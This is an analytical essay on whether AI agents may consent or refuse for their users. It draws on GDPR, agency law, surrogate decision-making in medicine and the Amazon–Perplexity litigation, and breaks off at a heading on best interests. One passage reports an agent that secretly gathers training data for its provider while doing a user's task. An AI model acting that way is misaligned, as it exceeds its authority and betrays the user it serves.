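# Standards for AI agents that give consent on behalf of their users

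## What it means for an AI agent to consent for someone

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a person instead of only answering questions. That person, here the user, is called the agent's principal. Agents browse websites, fill in forms, and make and pay for bookings. While doing this they encounter consent requests, which are requests for the principal to accept terms or to allow a named party to collect, use or receive data. Agents increasingly answer these requests without checking with the user each time.

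Suppose a woman tells her agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for three nights. The airline's website opens with a cookie banner, where the agent can accept or reject advertising trackers. Before payment, the agent has to tick a box accepting the terms of service. The booking form has a field for her passport number, and because she needs a wheelchair at the gate, the airline also wants information about her health. The hotel wants her passport number too, and its form has a box that would let it share her details with "selected partners". Her instructions mentioned none of this.

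The law treats these requests differently, although they look similar on a screen. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) explains that consent is one of six grounds on which an organisation in the European Union may process personal data. The airline may therefore be able to collect a passport number without her consent, simply because it cannot fly her without one. Health data is subject to different rules, and in one of the Board's examples an airline asks for explicit consent from a passenger who needs help to travel. Accepting general terms does not count as agreeing to the use of one's data.

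### What consent does

Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller who is late for a flight and wants to borrow a car. Taking the car without the owner's consent would wrong the owner. Consent removes the traveller's duty to leave the car alone, but no other duty, so borrowing it may still be wrong on balance if the owner's family badly needs it that week. Consent to data collection is limited in the same way. Tracking that would otherwise wrong the user becomes permissible when she agrees to it, but on the Board's reading her agreement does not legitimise collection that is unnecessary for the stated purpose and fundamentally unfair.

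Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. On the mental state view, it is enough to waive one's claim inwardly. On the behavioural view, one must also communicate the waiver, or at least try to. Both views require something in the consenter's mind, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that a person must intend to consent and thereby change how the parties stand morally. But when an AI agent clicks "accept" on a banner that the user never saw, it communicates consent without her having had any thought about that banner. If the click counts as her consent, that is because of something she did earlier, when she put the agent to work.

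Renzo argues that consent also serves the party who receives it, such as the airline, which needs to know which duties it still has in order to avoid doing wrong. A website that registers a click from the user's browser may be unable to tell whether the click came from her own decision, a rule she set or a guess by the agent.

### The conditions of valid consent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent in medical ethics is valid when the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and acts voluntarily. European data protection law requires that consent be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that withdrawing it be as easy as giving it.

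Capacity is the condition for consent that an AI agent's user normally meets easily. This makes her different from the patients covered by medicine's rules on deciding for others, which apply only when a patient has lost capacity or never had it.

The requirement that consent be informed is harder to apply. The Board says the person must learn, at a minimum, who wants the data, for what purposes, what kind of data it is and that she may withdraw. An agent can read a whole privacy policy in seconds, so it may have more of the relevant facts than the user would ever have gathered, but the user herself does not have them. How much that matters depends on an unsettled dispute about what disclosure is for. Some philosophers hold that valid consent requires the person to understand what she agrees to, while others hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if she neglects it. On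 the second view, leaving the reading to an agent may not make the user's consent any less valid.

Whether an agent's answers are voluntary depends largely on the options available, so they can be involuntary even though nobody can intimidate an agent in the ordinary sense. The Board describes a photo-editing app that refuses to work unless users let it collect their location for advertising. Consent to that collection is not free, because editing photos does not require the user's location, and this remains true when an agent gives the consent.

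The more specific consent has to be, the harder it is to delegate. In the EU a person has to agree to each purpose separately. Bioethicists also usually disapprove of patients giving a physician carte blanche, and encourage specific consent as treatment proceeds. However, since 2018 US federal rules have let people who give blood in a trial authorise its use in future trials without agreeing to each one. A user who tells an agent to deal with all the pop-ups has given it something close to carte blanche. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of which decisions people should be able to hand to third parties "complex and under-explored", even for medicine.

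A person cannot withdraw consent that she does not know was given, so an agent that consents silently prevents her from withdrawing it unless the agent keeps a record that she can read. Companies also need a record, because the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires them to be able to show that the person consented.

All of these conditions apply to giving consent, and refusing requires much less. In medicine, a refusal often stands even when the patient lacks the information or capacity that autonomous consent would require. Refusing is therefore legally and morally simpler for an agent than consenting, however much it inconveniences the user.

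### Transmitting, applying and forming a choice

Suppose the user is watching the screen and tells the agent to reject the airline's trackers, and it clicks "reject". The agent has transmitted a choice that she made, so the only mistake it can make is to transmit that choice incorrectly.

Suppose instead that last month she told the agent never to accept advertising trackers and to give her passport number only to airlines and hotels, and the agent now applies that rule. A rule or choice that the principal set down beforehand for cases of a certain kind is an advance instruction. Instructions to refuse are easy to honour, but instructions to accept can fail the specificity condition. In its comments on browser settings, the Board accepts that people might consent through such settings, but only if the settings distinguish between purposes and name the companies that will control the data.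 An instruction to "accept analytics cookies everywhere" would fall short because it doesn't name the companies.

Neither the command nor the rule covers the hotel's box about "selected partners", and the user has never thought about it. If the agent ticks the box, or leaves it empty because it thinks she would want it empty, the agent has made a choice that she never made. Its yes is then at best hypothetical consent, a claim that she would have agreed if she had considered the matter. That is weaker than a claim that she has agreed, and critics of "presumed consent" in medicine object when people treat the first claim as if it were the second.

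*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a website should treat an agent's activity as the user's own, as long as the agent stays within a scope she authorised and serves purposes she defined. This standard works well for transmitted choices and for rules. It helps less with the hotel's box, because it is unclear whether "book me a trip" authorises the agent to answer that question.

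When an agent answers a consent request by following the user's command or rule, an auditor can compare the answer with that recorded instruction. If the agent made the choice itself, the auditor has no such record and can judge the answer only by some standard for deciding on another person's behalf. The boundary between the two cases is not sharp, because an agent applying a rule as vague as "share only what is necessary" will still make many of the choices itself.

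### The standards that medicine uses

Medicine has long relied on surrogates, usually relatives, to make choices for patients who cannot decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of standards for these choices. If the patient left instructions in advance (an advance directive, or living will), the surrogate follows them. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. The surrogate uses the best interests standard, choosing what would be best for the patient, only when too little is known of the patient's wishes and values or the patient never had the capacity to decide. This order rests on the view that respect for a person's own choices outranks concern for her welfare.

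American courts did much to establish the practice. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, it was unsettled before 1976 who should decide about life support for an unconscious patient, and by what test. Karen Quinlan, aged 22, was in a vegetative state on a respirator when her father sought authority to have it withdrawn. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled that her right to refuse treatment survived her incapacity. The court held that the only practical way to preserve that right was to let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" as to whether she would exercise it. The judges gave no weight to what she had told friends earlier, so the family had to infer her choice without the most direct evidence of it. The opinion cites a 1969 Kentucky case and a 1972 Connecticut case in which courts had already used this doctrine, called "substituted judgment".

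The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) was stricter about evidence. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car accident in 1983, and her parents wanted to end her tube feeding. At 25 she had told a housemate that if sick or injured she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". Missouri's highest court found the remark too unreliable to show what she intended. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision. It ruled that a state may demand clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own wishes, and need not accept the substituted judgment of close relatives without substantial proof that their views reflect the patient's.

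A designer of agents can choose between the standards of proof in the two cases. A user's remark that she cares about privacy doesn't directly address the hotel's partners, just as Cruzan's remarks didn't directly address feeding tubes. The New Jersey approach would still let the agent act on its best judgment of what the user would want, while Missouri's would require firmer evidence first.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes the Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990, which requires that patients be told they can put their treatment preferences in writing. Many never do, so most US states rank the relatives who may act as surrogates and instruct them to use substituted judgment. Even patients who do write a directive leave gaps, because no directive covers every clinical situation. *A mixed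 methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) reports that legislation in the United Kingdom combines substituted judgment with best interests, and that US states are moving towards best interests.

### How a user differs from a patient

Surrogates decide for patients who usually cannot be asked, and substituted judgment replaces a decision that the person is unable to make. An AI agent's user is usually awake, competent and reachable by phone notification, so the obvious course is for the agent to ask her.

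Asking about every request, however, would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and it would not produce good answers. The European Data Protection Board warns of "click fatigue" among people who face many consent requests a day, as the requests lose their warning effect and people stop reading them. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report from a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) expect the same if agents seek explicit consent for every decision. The report suggests that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, though where to set that threshold remains an open question. Asking the principal to decide is called deferral. An agent can defer, unlike the surrogate of an unconscious patient, but each question makes the user a little less likely to read the next one.

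The user's earlier instructions also carry less weight when she is present to revise them. A living will carries great weight partly because the patient can no longer change it. If a user tells the agent today to give the hotel's partners her address, that instruction overrides the rule she set last month.

Surrogates also make fewer decisions than AI agents, and graver ones. Batteux and colleagues cite US figures in which at least 70 per cent of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, while only about 5 per cent of patients are able to make that decision themselves. The trip to Lisbon produced half a dozen requests before the user had packed, none of them grave. But small disclosures add up. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries, from which someone could infer when the home is empty.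 Because requests recur, a user can also review her agent's past answers and correct it before it gives many more.

An agent can consent where the user would have refused (a wrong grant) or refuse where she would have consented (a wrong refusal). A wrong grant is usually harder to correct, because the agent often cannot get the data back. If it gives the user's address to a restaurant and the booking fails, the restaurant still has the address. After a wrong refusal, the user can usually try again, though sometimes she loses the booking. In *Cruzan*, the U.S. Supreme Court described a more severe version of this asymmetry, reasoning that wrongly continuing life-sustaining treatment leaves room for a later correction, while wrongly ending it does not.

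The last difference is loyalty. A surrogate is typically a spouse, a parent or a child, while an AI agent is built by a company with its own interests. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that AI agents gain no private benefit from the content they reach for their users. That may be true of the software, but it is less convincing for the company behind it. The same paper describes an abuse in which an agent gathers training data for its model provider while carrying out the user's task. By the standards of agency law, which governs people who act for others, such an agent has exceeded its authority. Jenkins and colleagues add subtler influences that may be legal, including default settings, contract terms and the commercial incentives of developers and advertisers.

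The courts knew that relatives can also have bad motives, and the New Jersey judges did not let the Quinlan family act alone. Before anyone could withdraw the respirator, the physicians had to conclude that there was no reasonable possibility of recovery, and a hospital ethics committee had to agree. An AI agent that ticks a box on a booking form ordinarily has no one to consult except the user, whom it was meant to save the trouble of deciding.

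## Deciding whether the agent may consent at all

An agent can predict its user's wishes perfectly and still have no right to act on them, just as a man who knows how his wife would vote may not cast her ballot. Anyone designing or judging an agent therefore has to establish whether it may answer a request for consent at all before choosing a standard. That depends on what authority the user gave it and whether the law governing the request lets anyone else answer for her. If the agent lacks authority to consent, it should leave the decision to the user.

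### Authority and duties in agency law

In common law countries, the law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. The standard summary of this law in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, which arises when one person "manifests assent" to another acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees to do so.

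A principal's assent gives a human agent actual authority to do what he reasonably believes she wants, judging by what she has said and done. This includes the acts she named and whatever is necessary or incidental to them. If she asks a human travel agent to book a flight and hotel in Lisbon, he may give the airline her passport number, because she cannot fly without it. But he may not let the hotel pass her details to its "selected partners", because the booking does not require that and nothing she said suggests she wants it. By the same test, an AI agent told only to "book me a trip" should leave the hotel's data-sharing box unticked.

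Open-ended goals make the limits of an agent's authority harder to determine. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform with an investment of $100,000. It is unclear whether the agent may use any platform, or how often it should ask for her consent.

Apparent authority can also bind a principal. If her own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that the human agent may act for her, she cannot escape the deal because she had privately forbidden it. The idea fits online agents uncomfortably well, because the hotel sees only a session in the user's name and not any instruction she gave her agent to refuse all marketing.

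A human agent owes his principal a duty of loyalty, which requires him to act for her benefit and avoid conflicts of interest. He could not, for example, accept advertising trackers because the advertiser pays him. He must also take reasonable care, for instance by reading terms before he accepts them, and obey lawful instructions. The principal may revoke his authority at any time, even if she promised not to, and the revocation takes effect once he has notice of it. But revoking authority doesn't undo what he has already agreed to, so a user who switches off her AI agent still has to withdraw the consents it gave, one company at a time.

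### When the agent is software

The Restatement's definition of agency requires two persons, and an AI agent is not legally a person. The commentary to the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a user who sends an AI agent to book her trip is using a tool to book it herself, rather than appointing someone to act for her.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An airline's terms can therefore bind a user who never saw them if her agent accepted them.

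The tool view also determines who usually pays for mistakes. If a human agent exceeds his authority, the principal may be able to disown the deal or recover her loss from him. Software has no assets and cannot be sued, so the loss tends to fall on whoever put it to work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Air Canada, which was held liable after its customer service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer, and a founder who honoured the prices his AI tools had misquoted to customers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sometimes lets an individual undo her own error in dealing with a company's electronic agent, but it does not cover an error by her own agent. Whether she can recover anything from the agent's developer depends on the developer's terms and on consumer and product liability law.

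The duties in agency law do not automatically carry over to AI agents. Desai and Riedl find that loyalty and conflicts of interest are missing from current work on aligning agents with their users. They propose using agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers would build into the software. Kolt is less confident that familiar remedies will work, since incentives, monitoring and enforcement may have little effect on a system that makes uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Desai and Riedl reply that software may be easier to monitor than a person.

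When an agent answers consent requests, its loyalty to its user is harder to audit than its obedience. Obedience can probably be checked, because the agent can log each answer as a separate event. But the log may not reveal that the developer's commercial interests made the agent readier to accept.

### Whether data protection law accepts the agent's yes

Contract law may attribute an agent's click to the user, but consent under the GDPR must also meet four conditions, and the user must indicate her wishes by a statement or a clear affirmative action. If the agent ticks a hotel's consent box that the user never sees, it is unclear whether she has indicated her wishes.

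The requirement that consent be freely given is the easiest to meet. If a hotel will take the booking with the consent box unticked, the choice is free, and using an agent does not change that.

Whether consent is specific depends on what the user told the agent beforehand. A rule that lets named hotels send her their own offers might pass the European Data Protection Board's test for browser settings, but a general profile of how much she cares about privacy would not.

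The requirement that consent be informed creates a problem for treating the AI agent as a tool. When a human agent learns something relevant to his task, the law of agency generally treats the principal as knowing it too, but that rule assumes the agent is a person. If the AI agent is only the user's tool, the law can attribute its click to the user, but it has no obvious basis for treating the user as knowing what was in the privacy policy the software processed.

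Consent must also be unambiguous. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent to cookies. The company cannot tell from such a box whether the user even noticed it. A company may learn just as little about a user's wishes from a box ticked by her agent. However, the lottery company ticked its own box, whereas the user chose her agent and may have given it rules. Setting a precise rule is an affirmative act that indicates what she wants, and it is much stronger evidence than installing an agent that later guesses.

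An agent can therefore pass on the user's own choice, and can probably apply a rule that identifies the purpose and the recipient. Consent that the agent decides on by itself is unlikely to be valid. The case for letting the agent consent is weakest for the airline's question about the user's health, where the usual legal basis under the GDPR is explicit consent, so the agent should ask her. Much of the legal risk falls on the company, which has to prove that she consented. The user's risk is practical, because a hotel that believes it has her consent will share her address whether or not a court would later agree.

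The GDPR provides for one person to consent for another in the case of children. When an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it for a child under 16, or under a lower age set by the member state, which cannot be below 13. The GDPR has no equivalent rule for adults who want to appoint someone to consent for them, and the lack of one neither permits nor forbids delegation.

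Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, tries to avoid this gap by proposing an agent that would answer routine requests from a profile of the user's motivation and knowledge about privacy, and pass uncertain or high-risk requests to the user. Freiberger argues that the agent should legally count as "a decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy", since the user configures the profile, reviews the important decisions and can audit the rest.

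The description fits the requests that the agent passes on to the user better than the routine ones it handles itself. In one of Freiberger's examples, the agent of an "unconcerned" user automatically accepts analytics cookies on news sites. The sites have already collected her data by the time she audits the choice. The agent is deciding on those requests, even if its developer describes its role differently. Freiberger leaves open who should be responsible for the agent's mistakes, and warns that vendors' incentives could lead it to serve them instead of the user.

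*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* takes the opposing view, that a properly authorised agent is a delegate. It argues that a person who exercises an entitlement through a delegate is using her own, so the delegate does not need a new one. This is persuasive for access, since someone who may read a newspaper's website may reasonably send an agent to read it for her. Consent is different because it gives up a protection, and under the GDPR its validity depends on what the person herself knew and wished. If the law requires the decision to be hers, she may be entitled to consent but unable to do so through an agent.

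In January 2026 the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, published its "early thoughts" on agentic AI. According to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO was the first data protection regulator to address the subject, though its report is not formal guidance. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the ICO's warning that agents may unexpectedly come across or infer sensitive data, such as health information, and that explicit consent may then be difficult to rely on.

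Spain's authority followed in February with the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), which discusses, among other things, the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* explains that the guidance separates such decisions from other automated actions that still carry risk, including entering contracts and sending information to third parties. An agent that answers consent requests does both. However, the Spanish guidance addresses organisations that use agents to process personal data, and the British report also covers what organisations must consider. Their position differs from that of a person whose own agent faces a cookie banner.

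### Refusing on someone's behalf

The law accepts automated refusal much more readily than automated consent. The GDPR lets users of online services exercise their right to object "by automated means using technical specifications", but has no equivalent provision for consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that websites accept machine-readable consent as well as machine-readable refusals, but only where the consent meets the existing conditions. The proposal would give agents a technical way to communicate consent without settling whether that consent is valid.

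California has gone furthest. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell businesses to stop selling or sharing their personal information, or authorise someone else to do so for them. The regulations define an authorised agent as a natural person or a business entity, so an AI agent cannot be one, though the company that runs it can. The company needs the consumer's signed permission. A business may ask for proof of that permission, but may not make the consumer confirm it directly. In March 2025 the state's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500 for violations that included requiring such confirmation.

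Californians can also opt out without appointing anybody. A browser can send each website an opt-out preference signal, such as Global Privacy Control, and the business must treat it as a valid request. From January 2027, another state law will require browsers to offer a setting that sends this signal.

The same California Act lets a browser setting refuse on a consumer's behalf but is far stricter about consent. Its definition of consent resembles the GDPR's, and adds that only someone with a formal legal appointment may give it for her: a legal guardian, a conservator or a person who holds her power of attorney.

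There are good reasons to require less authority for an agent to refuse consent than to grant it. A refusal is easier to correct, normally leaves the user's rights unchanged, and gives strangers nothing they could misuse. But these reasons assume that the refusal reflects the user's wishes and does her little harm, and either assumption can fail. In 2012 Microsoft shipped Internet Explorer 10 with an earlier signal, Do Not Track, switched on by default. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body announced that its members need not honour the signal, because Microsoft, not the user, had made the choice. The objection was self-interested, but a default is weaker evidence of what a user wants than a setting she chose.

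The consequences of refusing matter more for agents, since they meet consent requests in the middle of tasks. An agent that withholds a passenger's health information from the airline may leave her without a wheelchair at the gate. Refusing can also exceed the agent's authority if it defeats the task she set. A general instruction to protect her privacy is enough for the agent to turn down trackers and partner offers. But if refusing would lose her the service she asked for, the agent should have a rule that covers the case or ask her.

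### The user's permission and the platform's

Even clear permission from the user may not be enough, because the website may object to agents altogether. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a dispute over this since November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. It alleged that the assistant did not identify itself and that its use broke Amazon's terms of service.

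On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that the judge found Amazon likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not the account holders had. Under this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The court had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where, according to Mondaq's summary, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have willingly given that party their passwords.

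The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March, and a three-judge panel vacated it on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing Amazon was the user, through her own computer. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

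*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* had argued for this result a few weeks earlier, but on different grounds. The paper treats the agent as the user's delegate, while the court treated it as her tool. The difference matters to the user because, if she is the one who accesses the site, she may also be the one held responsible for that access. Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, given a footnote that preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman also expects disputes over how much a provider may do to help its users before the law treats the provider as the one acting.

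The panel decided only what "access" means in the anti-hacking laws and left other claims open, including torts. The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's petition for a rehearing, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The appeals court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, so the August ruling stands and the case is back in the district court.

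Amazon changed its approach on 21 September by filing an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a popup stating that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If that argument succeeds, the platform's refusal to admit an agent will rest on the user's own earlier consent. An agent that accepts a website's terms on a user's behalf could be agreeing to a clause that bans it from the site. It should look for such a clause before accepting, and tell the user if it finds one.

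### When the user loses capacity

All of this assumes that the user can answer if her agent asks. A stroke or advancing dementia may leave her unable to. At common law, a human agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, although under the Restatement the agent may rely on that authority until he has notice of the loss. An AI agent that handles cookie banners and subscription renewals has no reliable way to notice this and could keep answering for her for months.

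A durable power of attorney solves the problem for human agents by letting a person who still has capacity appoint someone whose authority continues after she loses it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, makes powers of attorney durable unless the document provides otherwise. Under the Act, the appointee must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. Medicine's standards apply directly to data decisions here, because the principal cannot decide and someone has legal authority to decide for her. The order of the standards varies between jurisdictions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires every decision made for the person to be in her best interests, and the decision-maker must consider her wishes and values when working out what those interests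 are.

An AI agent cannot hold a power of attorney, since the appointee must be a person or an organisation. A son who holds his mother's power of attorney could presumably use an AI agent as a tool, but only to access what he may access himself. For example, under an American model law on digital assets, he can obtain the contents of her emails from the provider only if the power of attorney expressly grants that authority.

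Supported decision-making lets people who need help deciding choose a supporter, who explains the options and communicates their decision but does not make it for them. Texas legally recognized supported decision-making agreements in 2015. The committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants support to replace substitute decision-making altogether. When nobody can determine what a person wants, the committee asks for the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of a judgment about their interests. An agent that reads a privacy policy aloud in plain language and then waits for the user's answer would fit supported decision-making well. Freiberger's decision aid comes close to this model whenever it passes a request to the user.

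India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 allows a form of advance appointment. A person may nominate another individual to exercise her rights under the Act if she dies or becomes unable to exercise them through "unsoundness of mind or infirmity of body". The nominee must be an individual, so neither software nor the company behind it qualifies. The rights include obtaining information about her data, having it corrected or erased, and pursuing complaints. A nominee can probably also withdraw consent, since the Act describes that as a right. It is less certain that a nominee can give new consent, because the Act does not list this among the rights, although it lets a lawful guardian act for a person with a disability. The section on nomination does not specify whether the nominee should decide by her known wishes, her interests or some other test.

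## Choosing between instructions, predicted choice and best interests

Suppose a user is borrowing $10,000 over four years to buy a car and has left the paperwork to her agent. The lender will charge her 11 per cent interest, or 9 per cent if she lets it see her bank transactions. It asks for the last twelve months of transactions now and monthly updates until she has repaid the loan. Sharing would save her about $460 in interest. By the final payment, the lender would have five years of her transactions, which show where she shops, which doctors she pays, what she gives to her church and which friends send her money.

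The agent has some evidence of what she wants. Last year, when a payment app offered to share her purchases with her contacts, she told the agent to "keep my spending private". Since then she has herself approved two requests for bank data, one from a landlord who wanted three months of statements before renting her a flat, and one from a budgeting app that wanted continuing access to one of her accounts. Suppose also that neither the law nor her arrangement with the agent prevents it from answering the lender, and that the offer stays open for three days.

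In medicine, someone deciding for a patient would try instructions first, then substituted judgment, then best interests. *Deciding for Others* (Lawrence 2009), a commentary on a hospital case, takes this order from a book of the same name by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Some of the reasons for this order apply to the borrower much better than others.

### Following her instruction

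Doctors follow advance instructions because the patient made the decision herself while she still could. In their book chapter *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity* (online 2012), Buchanan and Brock add that instructions can protect a patient from futile treatment and spare other people costs she does not want them to bear. Similarly, an instruction about privacy may protect both the borrower from misuse of her data and the friends whose payments appear in her statements.

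An agent that took "keep my spending private" literally would refuse the lender, but she probably did not mean the instruction to cover lenders. Lawrence discusses a fictional patient, Mr. Abbot, who wrote that he would not want resuscitation if dementia left him unable to recognise his family or friends. He now has dementia and enjoys life in his nursing home, but he has pneumonia and will probably need a breathing tube. His children want him to have it. Many hospitals treat intubation separately from resuscitation, so his directive may not apply to the tube. It is also unclear whether failing to recognise a relative on one bad day is enough to bring the directive into force.

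The borrower's instruction has similar gaps. "Private" could mean hidden from her friends, from anyone who might sell the data, or from everybody. When she said it, she was talking about an app that would show her purchases to people she knows, and no one had yet offered her a cheaper loan. Dresser (1986), in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, notes that instructions written in advance cannot take account of later information, and that they are made without the discussion through which people often work out what their values imply. Lawrence concludes that whoever applies a directive still makes crucial decisions about when and how to apply it. An agent that refuses the lender because of her remark is making such a decision.

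A more radical objection is that even a clear instruction may have no authority over what happens later. The law professors Rebecca Dresser and John Robertson made it in *Quality of Life and Non-Treatment Decisions for Incompetent Patients* (1989). According to Tiffany's summary in *Care of the Dying* (2002), they argued that courts had made three errors since *Quinlan*: treating patients who could no longer choose as if they were choosing, assuming that a patient's old choices revealed her present interests, and assuming that autonomy includes a right to control one's future by directive. Dresser and Robertson wanted doctors to go by the patient's current interests instead, so that someone like Mr. Abbot would get treatment if his present life was good for him.

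Rhoden (1990), in *The Limits of Legal Objectivity*, defended advance directives. Rorty's *Reading SAL Week 7*, a set of lecture notes on the exchange, explains the central argument, which is that a directive is weak if it is only evidence of what the patient prefers but much stronger if it is an actual choice. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood in writing and loses capacity the next day. If only present interests counted, doctors could give him a transfusion at once, and most people would think they had wronged him. Shelton and Geppert (2025) were still arguing with a critic over directives about feeding people with dementia.

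Most of this dispute does not apply to the borrower, because she can revise her instruction whenever she likes and so is not bound by her earlier decisions. Rhoden's distinction between a choice and evidence of a preference is still useful. If the borrower had set a rule that no lender may have continuing access to her accounts, that would be a choice, and the agent should refuse the lender without working out whether $460 might have tempted her. Her remark about the payment app is closer to evidence of a preference. Rhoden held that such remarks deserve some respect but are less binding than a directive, so the agent has to weigh hers against everything else it knows.

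### Predicting her choice

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces it to English cases such as *Ex Parte Whitbread* (1815). Until then, courts could spend an incapacitated person's property only in ways that benefited him, so they could not give any of it to relatives in need, even when he would clearly have wanted them to. Substituted judgment let judges take his wishes into account. American courts later applied the idea to medical treatment. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, quoted in *An Ethical Façade?* (Curlin, Lawrence and Fredrickson, 2009), thought it unfair to take away a patient's decision-making rights merely because she is no longer autonomous.

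To apply this standard, the agent has to predict what the borrower would tell the lender. Her approvals suggest she would agree, although her remark suggests otherwise. Neither approval closely matches the lender's request. She showed the landlord three months of statements once, and could not have rented the flat otherwise. The budgeting app has continuing access, but only to one account, and it uses that access on her behalf.

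Courts have faced the same conflict between what people say and what they do. Dresser describes *In re Spring* (1980), about a 78-year-old man with dementia who needed dialysis to live. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed his family to stop it because his wife and son believed he would have wanted that. The court cited no clear evidence of his views, and he had gone along with the dialysis while he was apparently still competent. The judges gave his conduct too little weight. An agent that looked only at the borrower's approvals would give conduct too much weight, since people also go along with things they dislike.

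Torke, Alexander and Lantos, three physicians whom Phillips and Wendler cite among the critics, call this kind of prediction "complicated guesswork". Better data would improve the guesses, but it would not help where the person has no definite preference to predict. Phillips and Wendler point out that a person's values often leave several options open, as when she picks one of five favourite restaurants, and they see no value in predicting which socks an unconscious patient would have put on. The borrower's case may be partly like this. She might say yes if the lender describes 9 per cent as a discount for sharing, and no if it describes 11 per cent as a surcharge for privacy. She might also answer differently at her desk than in a supermarket queue. There is then no single answer to what she would have chosen until someone specifies the wording and the occasion, and that decision may well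 determine the answer.

Another problem is explaining why a prediction should carry any authority. Doctors ask a competent patient to decide and then act on her decision, not on a prediction of it. Some critics whom Phillips and Wendler discuss conclude that substituted judgment has nothing to do with self-determination even for incapacitated patients, because those patients have not decided anything.

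That conclusion may be too harsh for a patient in a coma, since a prediction at least keeps her own outlook in the decision, but it seems right for the borrower. She can exercise her autonomy by answering the lender's question herself, so a prediction is not the best available form of it. The agent may act on its prediction only if she asked it to handle such requests for her, and only within the limits of what she delegated. When she set up the agent, she may well have meant it to handle cookie banners, but she is much less likely to have had requests for five years of bank transactions in mind.

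### Deciding by what is good for her

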